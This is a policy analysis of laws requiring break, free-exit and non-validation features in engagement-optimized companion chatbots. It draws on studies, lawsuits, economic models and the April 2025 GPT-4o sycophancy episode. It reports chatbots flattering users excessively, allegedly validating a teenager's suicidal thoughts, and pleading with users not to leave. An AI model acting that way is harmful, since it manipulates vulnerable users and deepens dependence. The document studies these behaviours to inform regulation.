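# Legal minimum welfare features for AI products optimized for engagement

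## What engagement-driven chatbots are and what the law now requires

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many sessions. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples in the West, and XiaoIce is a Chinese one. Users chat with a character that may play a friend, mentor or romantic partner, and the software stores details from earlier conversations and brings them up again. Many people use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT for companionship too. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults in which 33% said they had used AI for company, socializing or emotional comfort in the previous twelve months, and 4% said they did so daily. Most of these users had turned to a general-purpose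 assistant, and only about one in twenty to a product built for companionship. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) cites an estimate by the advocacy group Common Sense Media that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month.

Many of these products earn more the longer and more often people use them. The operator is the business that makes the chatbot available and carries the legal duties. It therefore has a reason to design for long sessions and frequent returns, whether or not they benefit the user. Since November 2025, New York, California, China and a growing number of other jurisdictions have responded with laws requiring protective features. A legal floor is a minimum set of such features that every covered product must have.

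### How a chatbot comes to be optimized for engagement

Engagement optimization means tuning a product to increase measured use, such as minutes, messages or return visits. Companies do this to earn revenue. Most companion apps are "freemium," according to *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). Basic conversation is free and the company charges for the rest, so a free user who keeps coming back is a likely subscriber. Advertising rewards use more directly, because each extra minute of chat creates more space for ads. Knox and colleagues list commercial incentives and engagement targets among the probable causes of harmful companion behavior, and they cite XiaoIce as a system whose developers explicitly optimized it for engagement. Their paper is conceptual, though, and they offer these causal links as hypotheses to be tested.

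A company can build an engagement-optimized chatbot without intending to make it compulsive. Once a language model can produce fluent text, developers train it further on human judgments. People rate or compare its answers, developers turn the ratings into a numerical reward, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers people rated well. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes how the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users to this reward in an April 2025 update of GPT-4o. The updated model was markedly more flattering than its predecessor.

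Companies then choose among the candidates by testing them on live users. In an A/B test, a small group of users gets the new version while everyone else keeps the old one, and the company compares the two. The measures OpenAI lists include ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", but it does not specify which patterns. Return visits are a routine usage measure in consumer software, and where a company counts them, the version that brings more people back has an advantage. Clicks and visit counts do not measure how the user is doing a month later.

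Kirk and colleagues measured how much such short-term signals can mislead developers. They modified an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, with a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's internal activations that researchers can add or subtract in chosen amounts. Adding it made the chatbot more "relationship-seeking", with more humor, simulated emotion, self-disclosure and claims of lived experience. Subtracting it made the chatbot cool and formal. Participants talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the month, they found the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than the others. A developer who trains on first impressions will therefore build in more of this behavior than people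 end up wanting.

The same team scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. In the experiment, attachment peaked at a moderate level of this behavior because very effusive versions put people off. Of the levels tested, the moderate one was closest to the typical 2025 model.

### The legal floor and its three features

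Besides limiting engagement, companion chatbot laws include other measures, such as notices that the chatbot is not human and protocols for users who mention suicide. Three features directly concern engagement: breaks, free exit and non-validation.

Breaks limit how long a person chats without interruption. The mildest form is a break reminder, which suggests stopping during a long session and which the user can dismiss. A forced break makes the product unusable for a while. A time limit caps minutes per session or per day. Any of these may be a default, a setting that applies unless someone entitled to change it does so. For children in California, that person will be a parent.

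Free exit means that a user can end a session, cancel a subscription or delete an account without obstruction. Exit friction is anything that makes this harder, such as a cancel button several menus deep or a character that pleads with the user to stay. Exit friction is often a dark pattern, a design choice that substantially impairs a user's ability to decide freely.

A non-validation default is a standard setting in which the chatbot's replies do not flatter users or endorse their views merely to please them. The replies can still be warm, and they can agree when the user has a point. The default addresses sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than the facts or context warrant. Training on ratings can encourage sycophancy because people often like to hear that they are right.

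### Heavy use, loneliness and wellbeing

The case for requiring minimum welfare features rests partly on the claim that heavy use makes people worse off. In March 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published an experiment on this question, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice, a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (open-ended, personal, non-personal). After adjustment for scores at the start, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialized less with others, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use.

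The researchers randomized the mode and topic of conversation but let participants decide how long to chat, and people who are becoming lonelier may well chat longer. Every group used a chatbot, so the slight overall fall in loneliness over the month could reflect the season or the holidays, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. In the randomized comparisons, voice users were a little less lonely than text users who chatted for the same amount of time, but this advantage faded with longer daily use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but less dependent on the chatbot.

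A November 2026 trial by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoids the first problem by randomly assigning how long people went without AI assistants. The 625 participants were American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Software blocked their access to more than thirty AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, whose members also met more people in person. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey. Emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change.

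This is better causal evidence than the earlier correlation, but the effect is small. The participants are also a poor match for the users a companion law is meant to protect, since some 84% of them used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Their written answers suggest that abstaining helped because people asked a colleague or a friend instead of a chatbot. The benefit did not vary with how long people said they used AI each day, which gives little support to rules based on minutes of use. It was larger for those who had held an account for longer.

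The long-run evidence on companion users is still correlational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about twelve months later. Those who were using it intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. Use at the first survey had no direct association with wellbeing a year later. The associations are weak, and almost two thirds of the sample had dropped out. The follow-up survey also measured chatbot use, human contact and wellbeing at the same time, so loneliness could as easily have led to heavy use as resulted from it.

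In other experiments, AI companions relieved loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues report six studies. In one, talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, participants used a companion for a week and the relief recurred. Feeling heard accounted for more of the effect than the chatbot's conversational skill did.

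Those studies looked at loneliness before and after a conversation. Trials that ask about it after some weeks have mostly found no change:

- UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia with 296 first-year students. Those who chatted daily with a supportive AI "friend" ended up no less lonely than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal, although the chats did ease negative mood. Only students who texted a randomly paired fellow student became less lonely.
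- Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to ten minutes a day of either Replika or word games for 21 days, and found no overall effect on social health or relationships.
- In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot rather than a formal one made no measurable difference to emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters did marginally worse emotionally than people who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations).

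These results are compatible with those of De Freitas and colleagues, since a chat may well reduce loneliness for an evening without reducing it over a month. Students also have plenty of people around them, and the UBC researchers say that more isolated people, such as the elderly, might benefit more.

Evidence that companion chatbots are habit-forming is more mixed than the public debate suggests. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking models made users sadder at parting and increased their wish for future AI companionship, even as they enjoyed the conversations less. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early signal of dependency, not a diagnosis. They estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 exposed to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and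 one for every 11 when the conversations are also personal. By contrast, the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in Guingrich and Graziano's follow-up, four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

The experiments that assigned people to chat involved much shorter daily use than the statutes regulate. The heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT study averaged under 28 minutes a day, whereas California's first break reminder appears after three hours. The evidence on very heavy use has to come from users' own accounts. For *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions and extracted 8,207 described interactions. The posts mention benefits about as often as harms (11,245 against 10,852), and the harms include disrupted daily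 lives, damaged relationships and failed attempts to quit. However, people who post in such forums are not typical users, and the researchers inferred the signs of addiction from the text. The 2026 scoping review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* similarly treats dependency-like use as documented for some subgroups, with no estimate yet of the effect on the population.

This is evidence of modest average effects and of a minority who may fare much worse. For a lawmaker, it makes a stronger case for inexpensive protections than for severe restrictions.

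### The Setzer and Raine cases

Legislators have acted mainly in response to deaths rather than evidence of average effects. Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he had become deeply invested in an AI character that subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts, according to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). The parties settled, so the claim was never tested at trial. Singer and Sheehan say Chinese policy circles also frequently cite the case.

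Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, validated his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI had designed the product to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility. California's 2026 statute on children and companion chatbots has the short title "Adam's Law".

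### The laws and their dates

New York's companion law took effect first, on November 5, 2025, and covers users of all ages, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. It requires a notice at the start of a session and every three hours after that, but operators only have to tell users that they are talking to a computer program. California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. For users the operator knows are minors, it also requires a notice every three hours, which must include a suggestion to take a break.

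China's Interim Measures took effect on July 15, 2026. They apply to services that simulate human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction, and they exclude customer service, work assistants and education. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarizes the Measures article by article.

California and New York, the first American states to regulate these chatbots, both went further in autumn 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119 on September 10. The chaptered text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), adds time limits and a provision on flattery for children. On October 28, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B, which bans a list of "unsafe" companion features for minors, as ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported. The bill print, New York State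 Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), leaves the state's 2025 law in force.

Other states have also passed laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve state laws at the start of September, including New York's first law and SB 243. The table shows the status of the laws as of December 2026.

| Law | In force | Users covered | Breaks | Free exit | Non-validation |
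|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 companion law | November 5, 2025 | All users | No; the three-hour notice says only that the chatbot is not human | No | No |
| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | All users for basic notices and crisis protocols; known minors for breaks | Break reminder at least every three hours | No | No |
| China, Interim Measures | July 15, 2026 | All users of emotional interaction services, with extra duties for minors and the elderly | Reminder every two hours of continuous use where a user shows signs of dependence; time limits for minors | Yes | Yes; ban on excessive catering to users |
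| New York, S9051B | January 1, 2027 | Minors, and anyone the operator has not established to be an adult | No | No | Yes; ban on flattery and sycophancy |
| California, SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Main duties July 1, 2027 | Under-18s; all users if the operator does not determine age | Usage reminders; default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day | In part; measures against discouraging breaks or urging a return | Yes; measures against excessive praise or flattery |
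| Hawaii | In force by September 2026 | All users, with extra duties for minors | Not among the common requirements | Not among the common requirements | Not among the common requirements |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington | During 2027 | All users; extra duties for minors except in Rhode Island | Varies; parents generally get screen-time tools | No common rule | No common rule; most restrict emotional manipulation of minors |
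| European Union, Digital Fairness Act | Proposal, not law | Consumers; scope not final | Not final | Not final | Not final |

Only the Chinese rules contain all three features, and only they routinely apply any of them to adults. For adults, the American laws mostly require notices and crisis protocols, except where an operator has not established a user's age.

California will probably require no break feature from January 1 to July 1, 2027. SB 1119 deletes the duties that SB 243 imposed toward known minors, including the break reminder, and sets no delayed date for the deletion. Most California statutes take effect on the January 1 after signature. If the deletion does too, the old reminder requirement will end on January 1, 2027, but the new reminders and time limits will not begin until July 1.

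The nine state laws due to take effect in 2027 differ in which products they cover. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, which includes many general-purpose assistants, while most of the others require human-like features and a relationship that lasts over several interactions.

In Europe, the Digital Fairness Act would revise consumer law more generally. The European Commission's 2025 consultation on the act covered addictive design, dark patterns and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. These topics overlap with breaks and free exit, but none appears to correspond to a rule on flattery.

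## Deciding which protections the market will not supply

Some of the features in these laws existed before any law required them. OpenAI, for instance, was already prompting ChatGPT users to take breaks during long sessions. A mandate for something companies already provide costs money to enforce and changes little, so a drafter needs a way to tell which protections will appear without a law. Four questions go most of the way:

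- Can buyers see the feature, or notice that it is missing, before they choose a product?
- Does the feature lower measured engagement?
- Does the harm it prevents come back to the company, through lawsuits or lost reputation?
- If one company adopts the feature alone, does a rival gain?

A company has little reason to resist a welfare feature that doesn't reduce use, and some bad publicity may be enough to get it built. If the feature does reduce use, the company needs something to make up for the loss, either customers who pick the product because of the feature or fewer lawsuits and scandals. If users would switch to a competitor, even a willing company may hold back until a rule binds both.

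These questions are only about whether the market will supply a feature. Companies also leave out features that users reasonably dislike, so a drafter still has to show that a missing feature is worth having.

### Why competition can leave users unprotected

The question about what buyers can see comes from research on hidden fees. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, asked why firms do not win customers by exposing their competitors' hidden charges. In their example, a Hilton room costs $100 to supply. Guests do not think about parking, phone calls or room service when they book, but they end up spending $20 on these extras, which cost the hotel nothing to provide. Competition therefore pushes the advertised rate down to $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100, includes the extras and warns travelers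 about Hilton's prices. Travelers who hear the warning can book the $80 room and avoid the extras by bringing a cell phone and taking a taxi, an inconvenience worth $10. Their total of $90 is still less than Transparent's $100, so none of them switch, and Transparent gains nothing from the warning even though Hilton loses its revenue from extras.

Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing." It holds only if the share of customers who overlook the extras exceeds the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price, which here is 10/20, or one half. If 60% of guests are unaware, the hotel collects an average of $12 per guest from extras, and competition sets the rate at $88. An informed guest pays $88 and bears $10 of inconvenience, for a total of $98, which is still less than the honest hotel's $100. If only 40% are unaware, the rate is $92, the informed guest's total is $102,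 and the honest hotel wins the business.

For a companion chatbot, the advertised part is the free or low price, and the hidden part is the pull to keep talking. A rival that advertises restraint may just teach people to use the free app with a phone timer. The analogy is loose, since the model is about money, and a lonely person may find it much harder to ration a companion than a hotel guest finds it to bring a phone. In the model, the honest seller does better when the hidden part is hard to avoid. Restrained chatbots could well sell to people who know they have a problem, but they would not reach people who have not noticed one.

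In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) model competition for consumers' time. Each platform first decides how addictive to make its free service. A consumer then chooses which platforms to join and how to divide her time among them. Each platform earns more revenue when she spends more time on it. A more addictive service is worth less to her overall, but once she has joined, she gains more from spending an additional minute on it.

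Suppose every platform starts with no addictive features and one of them adds a few. The consumer still joins, because the loss of quality is too slight to deter her, and she now spends more time there and less elsewhere. Every platform has the same incentive, so all of them add addictive features. This holds even when her total time is fixed, in which case the platforms gain nothing as a group and the consumer is worse off.

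Competition can also protect consumers, because those with good alternatives can refuse to join a badly degraded service. Ichihashi and Kim find that whether competition makes platforms more or less addictive depends on how scarce consumers' time is. When consumers have no time to spare, platforms can grow only by taking time from each other, and two competitors choose more addictive designs than a monopolist would. The reverse is true when consumers have plenty of time. Users cannot solve the problem by limiting their own use, because one person's restraint does not change what platforms build.

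One platform's choice can also change how its rivals behave. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives an example in which an app switches to extremely addictive content. The app then gets fewer visits, but they last longer. Its rival may respond by showing fewer ads, and may cut so many, at the expense of its profit, that its own users spend more time on it than before.

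These models assume that companies pursue revenue. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, instead imagine a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of chips because the guests keep emptying it. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After every item, the impulsive self carries on automatically with probability *p*. The reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. An item is worth *v* on average while the reflective self is interested and nothing afterward, and the time it takes is worth *W* elsewhere. If the user visits at all, then:

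- expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wants and the second covers those consumed after the user would rather have stopped. Take *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9. With no impulsive pull (*p* = 0), the user consumes 10 items and gains 10. If the company makes the content more worthwhile, so that *q* rises to 0.95, the session grows to 20 items and the benefit to 20. If the company instead strengthens the impulsive pull until *p* = 10/11, the session also grows to 20 items, but the benefit falls to zero. Session length is the same in both cases, so the company cannot tell them apart.

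Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can vary only how strongly its product pulls users in, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves users with no net benefit. Any stronger pull would make the visit a net loss, and users would quit altogether. Their model was meant for feeds of posts and videos and does not account for attachment to a character. But the measurement problem, that longer use may not mean greater benefit, also applies to any chatbot whose developers select versions by how much people use them.

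### An example with two companies

Suppose two chatbot companies, A and B, each decide whether to add a protective feature. The numbers are invented profits.

| | B does not protect users | B protects users |
|---|---|---|
| A does not protect users | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 11, B earns 8 |
| A protects users | A earns 8, B earns 11 | A earns 9.5, B earns 9.5 |

Company A earns more without the feature whatever B does. It earns 10 instead of 8 if B also omits the feature, and 11 instead of 9.5 if B includes it. B is in the same position, so both omit it and earn 10. A legal floor leaves only the outcome in which both include the feature and earn 9.5 (bottom right). Protection then costs each company 0.5, compared with 2 if it had acted alone.

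Both companies still prefer 10 to 9.5, so it would be worth up to 0.5 to each of them to defeat the law. Their opposition is evidence that the floor would cost them money, but not evidence about whether it would work. The case for the floor rests on the welfare of users, which the table does not include. Ignoring enforcement costs, the law is worthwhile if users gain more than the 1 that the companies lose in total.

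The companies would support a legal minimum only if mutual protection paid more than 10. Suppose it paid 10.5 because people trusted chatbots more. Both companies would want the law, and they would need it, since either could still earn 11 by dropping the feature while the other kept it. Ichihashi and Kim derive a similar result, in which a shared cap on addictiveness raises every platform's profit if addictive features are costly enough to develop. If mutual protection paid more than 11, a voluntary code would hold once both had joined.

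Lawsuits can bring about the same shift by making the absence of protection more expensive. Let *L* be the expected cost of lawsuits to a company without the feature, and leave the other payoffs as they were:

- If *L* is below 0.5, both companies oppose the floor.
- Between 0.5 and 1.5, both prefer the floor to the status quo, but neither protects users without it.
- Between 1.5 and 2, a voluntary code would hold, although neither company would go first.
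- Above 2, each company protects users whatever the other does, and the floor adds little.

Companies also compare a proposed law with the law they expect if it fails. A company that fears a rule worth 9 to it will campaign for one worth 9.5. A large company may also welcome compliance costs that are harder for a small rival to bear.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented test of this theory is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, for which the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023. By April 2025, it treated the rate at which people returned each day or week as an important measure.

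OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions of ChatGPT, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tried these on some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH by hand. A member of the team said that it felt off, with over-the-top praise and too much eagerness to keep the conversation going. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on Friday, April 25.

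OpenAI published its account a week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company acknowledged that some expert testers had found the model's behavior slightly off, and that it had launched the model anyway "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model." Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The two accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

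Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement on the episode, the company promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback. It later said it would block a launch over behavior problems even when A/B test results looked good.

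OpenAI had acted within days because of damage to its reputation. But the version it restored, a late-March update called GG, was among those that chief executive Sam Altman had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that through the spring and summer ChatGPT was a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people, who used it for many hours a day. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These reported cases cannot show how often flattery caused the crisis.

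Ridicule seems to work against flattery that users find absurd. It has done much less about milder flattery, which many people enjoy and which therefore does well in A/B tests. Buyers comparing products can hardly detect the milder kind, because to any one person it looks like an assistant that likes their ideas.

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and said they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, as Goutbeek (2026) recounts in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange." He told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more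 daily active users by year-end.

Turley's message describes a position like that of the company that earns 8 while its rival earns 11. The comparison is imperfect because these reports don't show that users were leaving for more flattering chatbots, and rivals may have been gaining for other reasons. The pressure also faded in one respect, as OpenAI later set GPT-4o's final retirement for February 13, 2026, despite renewed protests. By then, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, or about 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026).

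### What companies have supplied without a mandate

By November 2025, besides adding break reminders, OpenAI had begun to search conversations for discussion of suicide and self-harm, and parents could receive an alert if a child showed signs of planning self-harm. The company also planned age verification and a more restrictive model for teenagers. It was under considerable pressure from lawsuits. The Raine family had sued in August, after which OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and by November it faced five wrongful-death suits.

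A drafter who applied the four questions would expect most of these measures. A user can dismiss a break reminder in a second, so it probably reduces use very little. Parents can look for controls before they let a child have an account. The alerts address the harm most likely to end in court. GPT-5's cooler tone was a bigger commercial concession, and OpenAI soon softened it. In mid-October Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues," and customers could then choose a friendlier personality.

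Character.AI took a much more costly step. Facing the Garcia lawsuit and others, it announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, and would cap it at two hours a day until the ban took effect in late November. Heavy use is central to the product, and Goutbeek cites an average of 93 minutes of conversation a day per user. Liability is the most likely reason a company would give up so much use on its own, which corresponds to *L* rising above 2 in the two-company example.

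Voluntary protections can also disappear. Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, then reversed course after users reported grief like that of losing a partner, according to Goutbeek. The reversal shows how readily a company may abandon a restriction when attached users object. Where companies have already adopted protections under pressure, a legal minimum may matter mainly because it keeps those protections in place after the pressure eases.

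### Support for a floor, and opposition to it

Early in 2026 OpenAI joined Common Sense Media in proposing a California ballot measure that would have set comprehensive rules for chatbots. Child safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organizations criticized both its content and the decision to bypass the legislature, and the sponsors halted it. The Assembly privacy committee's July 2026 analysis of SB 1119 describes that bill and a parallel one, AB 2023, as later attempts to build on the measure's framework.

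A company that helps write a legal minimum has presumably decided that it can accept one. It might expect to gain from rules that bind its competitors, as in the middle range of *L*. It might also have feared a stricter law. In 2025 Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, which would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill but promised to develop another in 2026. OpenAI was therefore choosing between possible laws, so its sponsorship is weak evidence that it preferred regulation to no regulation.

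Trade associations objected to SB 1119, as the payoffs of 10 and 9.5 would predict. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless it was amended, calling its obligations overly prescriptive and burdensome. TechNet objected to its overlap with SB 243. American Innovators Network argued that it would impose disproportionate costs on startups. In the committee's summary, none of them objected that companies would lose engagement. Their objections may be sincere, and the one about startups deserves an answer in the drafting, because audits and risk assessments have fixed costs that a small company spreads over fewer users.

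The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, raises a more general objection. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) advises against regulating time limits or "scapegoating" sycophancy, and prefers parental controls and industry standards. Ambrose argues that families differ and that parents can adjust controls to suit their own child. That is a good reason to let parents change a setting, as SB 1119 does with its time limits, but a weaker reason to leave the initial setting to a company whose revenue may depend on it. Parental controls also don't protect adults, or children whose parents never use them.

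### The case that the market rewards restraint

Some business models weaken the incentive to capture users' time. In a version of Ichihashi and Kim's model where platforms charge a fixed price and earn nothing from attention, every platform chooses zero addictiveness because it can charge more for a better service. Chatbot companies that charge a flat subscription have another reason not to maximize use. Each reply adds to their computing costs, so a subscriber who gets good value from twenty minutes a day is more profitable than one who stays for three hours.

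In practice, most companion apps are freemium, so engagement still matters. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would bring ads to ChatGPT's free tier. Goutbeek expects ads to push the company toward designs that hold attention and encourage intimate disclosure, although OpenAI has committed to labeling ads and keeping them separate from answers. Charging everyone would not necessarily help. Ichihashi and Kim also show that when total attention is fixed, consumers can be better off with free, somewhat addictive services than with excellent paid ones.

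Churn, the rate at which customers leave, is another possible check, since a chatbot that wastes people's time should eventually lose them. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong made a related argument, saying that the company looks at whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Users may also correct some first impressions over time. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots lost much of their extra appeal within a month.

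In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, however, engagement climbs steadily until the user suddenly goes "cold turkey," so churn gives no warning. The company earns most by stopping just short of that point. Attachment also makes leaving harder. Goutbeek argues that it locks users into chatbots, much as friends and contacts lock them into social networks, and that companies that cultivate deeper bonds gain an advantage whether or not those bonds serve users.

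Companies' need for trust is probably the strongest reason to think the market will supply some protections. OpenAI withdrew HH without any legal order, and it replaced GPT-4o with a model that experts judged safer even though some customers disliked it. Both decisions suggest that companies do not always follow engagement figures. But OpenAI withdrew HH after public embarrassment, and it replaced GPT-4o in a year when it was learning of users in crisis. Such restraint is most plausible at large companies with paying customers and a reputation to protect, and least plausible at small companion apps that depend on free users and that journalists seldom examine.

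### Eight features sorted by likely supply

The table applies the four questions to eight features. The entries are judgments, and successful lawsuits could change several of them. The entries for flattery and exit friction also depend on experiments, which have found that people trust flattering models more and that manipulative farewells prolong chats.

| Feature | Can buyers see it? | Does it lower engagement? | Does the harm return to the company? | Does a rival gain? | Will the market supply it? |
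|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis referral for suicidal users | Rarely | Slightly | Yes, through lawsuits and press | Little | Mostly, but reliability in long chats is uncertain |
| Parental controls and alerts | Yes, parents can | Somewhat, where parents use them | Yes | Little | Mostly at large companies |
| Break reminder that users can dismiss | Rarely | Slightly | Sometimes | Little | In part; easy to weaken or remove |
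| Ban on open-ended chat for minors | Yes | Heavily | Yes | Yes | Only under severe legal pressure |
| Default time limit for minors | Yes, if advertised | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Unlikely as a default; more likely as an option for parents |
| Forced break for adults | Yes, and many would avoid it | Yes | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Exit without pleading or obstruction | Not until they try to leave | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Unlikely |
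| Non-validation default | Hardly | Yes, judging by GPT-4o | Quickly if the flattery is absurd, slowly if it is mild | Probably | Only against extreme flattery |

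## Choosing the kind of rule, with the record of building codes

A drafter who has decided that the market will not supply a protection must then choose among five kinds of rule. A specification rule requires a company to build a particular feature, such as a notice every three hours. A performance rule requires a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. The other three options are a default, a ban on a practice, and a general duty to take reasonable measures toward a goal.

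The table expresses one goal, that users can stop when they want to, in all five forms. The wording and numbers are only illustrations.

| Kind of rule | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Specification rule | The chat screen must always show an "End chat" button. One tap ends the session, and the chatbot sends nothing more until the user starts a new one. |
| Performance rule | In a yearly test with a representative sample of users, at least 95% of those asked to leave must manage it within ten seconds. |
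| Default | When a user says goodbye, the session closes and the app sends no invitations to return, unless the user has changed this setting. |
| Ban | An operator must not delay, obstruct or discourage a user who is trying to end a session. |
| General duty | An operator must take reasonable measures to ensure that users can end a session when they want to. |

### What each form costs to follow, inspect and evade

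The button is the cheapest of these to build and to check, since an inspector only has to open the app. It is also easy to evade, because a company can supply the button and still let the character plead with the user before they tap it. The rule also becomes outdated as products change, because a companion that people talk to through a speaker has no screen for a button.

The performance rule covers voice interfaces as well as screens, and a company that complies on paper but not in substance will probably fail the test. But someone has to recruit testers and run the test every year, and a regulator who distrusts the result has to repeat it. A company can still cheat by choosing testers who know the app well, or by tuning the chatbot to the test script.

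A default is easy to build, and an inspector can check it by opening a new account. Its weakness is that the product can persuade users to turn it off. If a character asks on the first evening whether it may send a good-morning message, many users will give up the protection before they know what it is for. The rule therefore has to state who may change the setting and how the product may ask.

A ban doesn't require the company to build anything, but someone has to read conversations to enforce it, and its boundary is unclear. For example, "Goodnight, I'll miss you" may or may not discourage a user from leaving. A bold company will reword its farewells until they are barely defensible, and a cautious one may remove friendly goodbyes that did no harm.

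Only a general duty covers tricks nobody has thought of yet. But companies don't know in advance what will satisfy it, so they spend money on lawyers and documentation. A prosecutor also has to argue each case from the beginning, usually after someone has been harmed.

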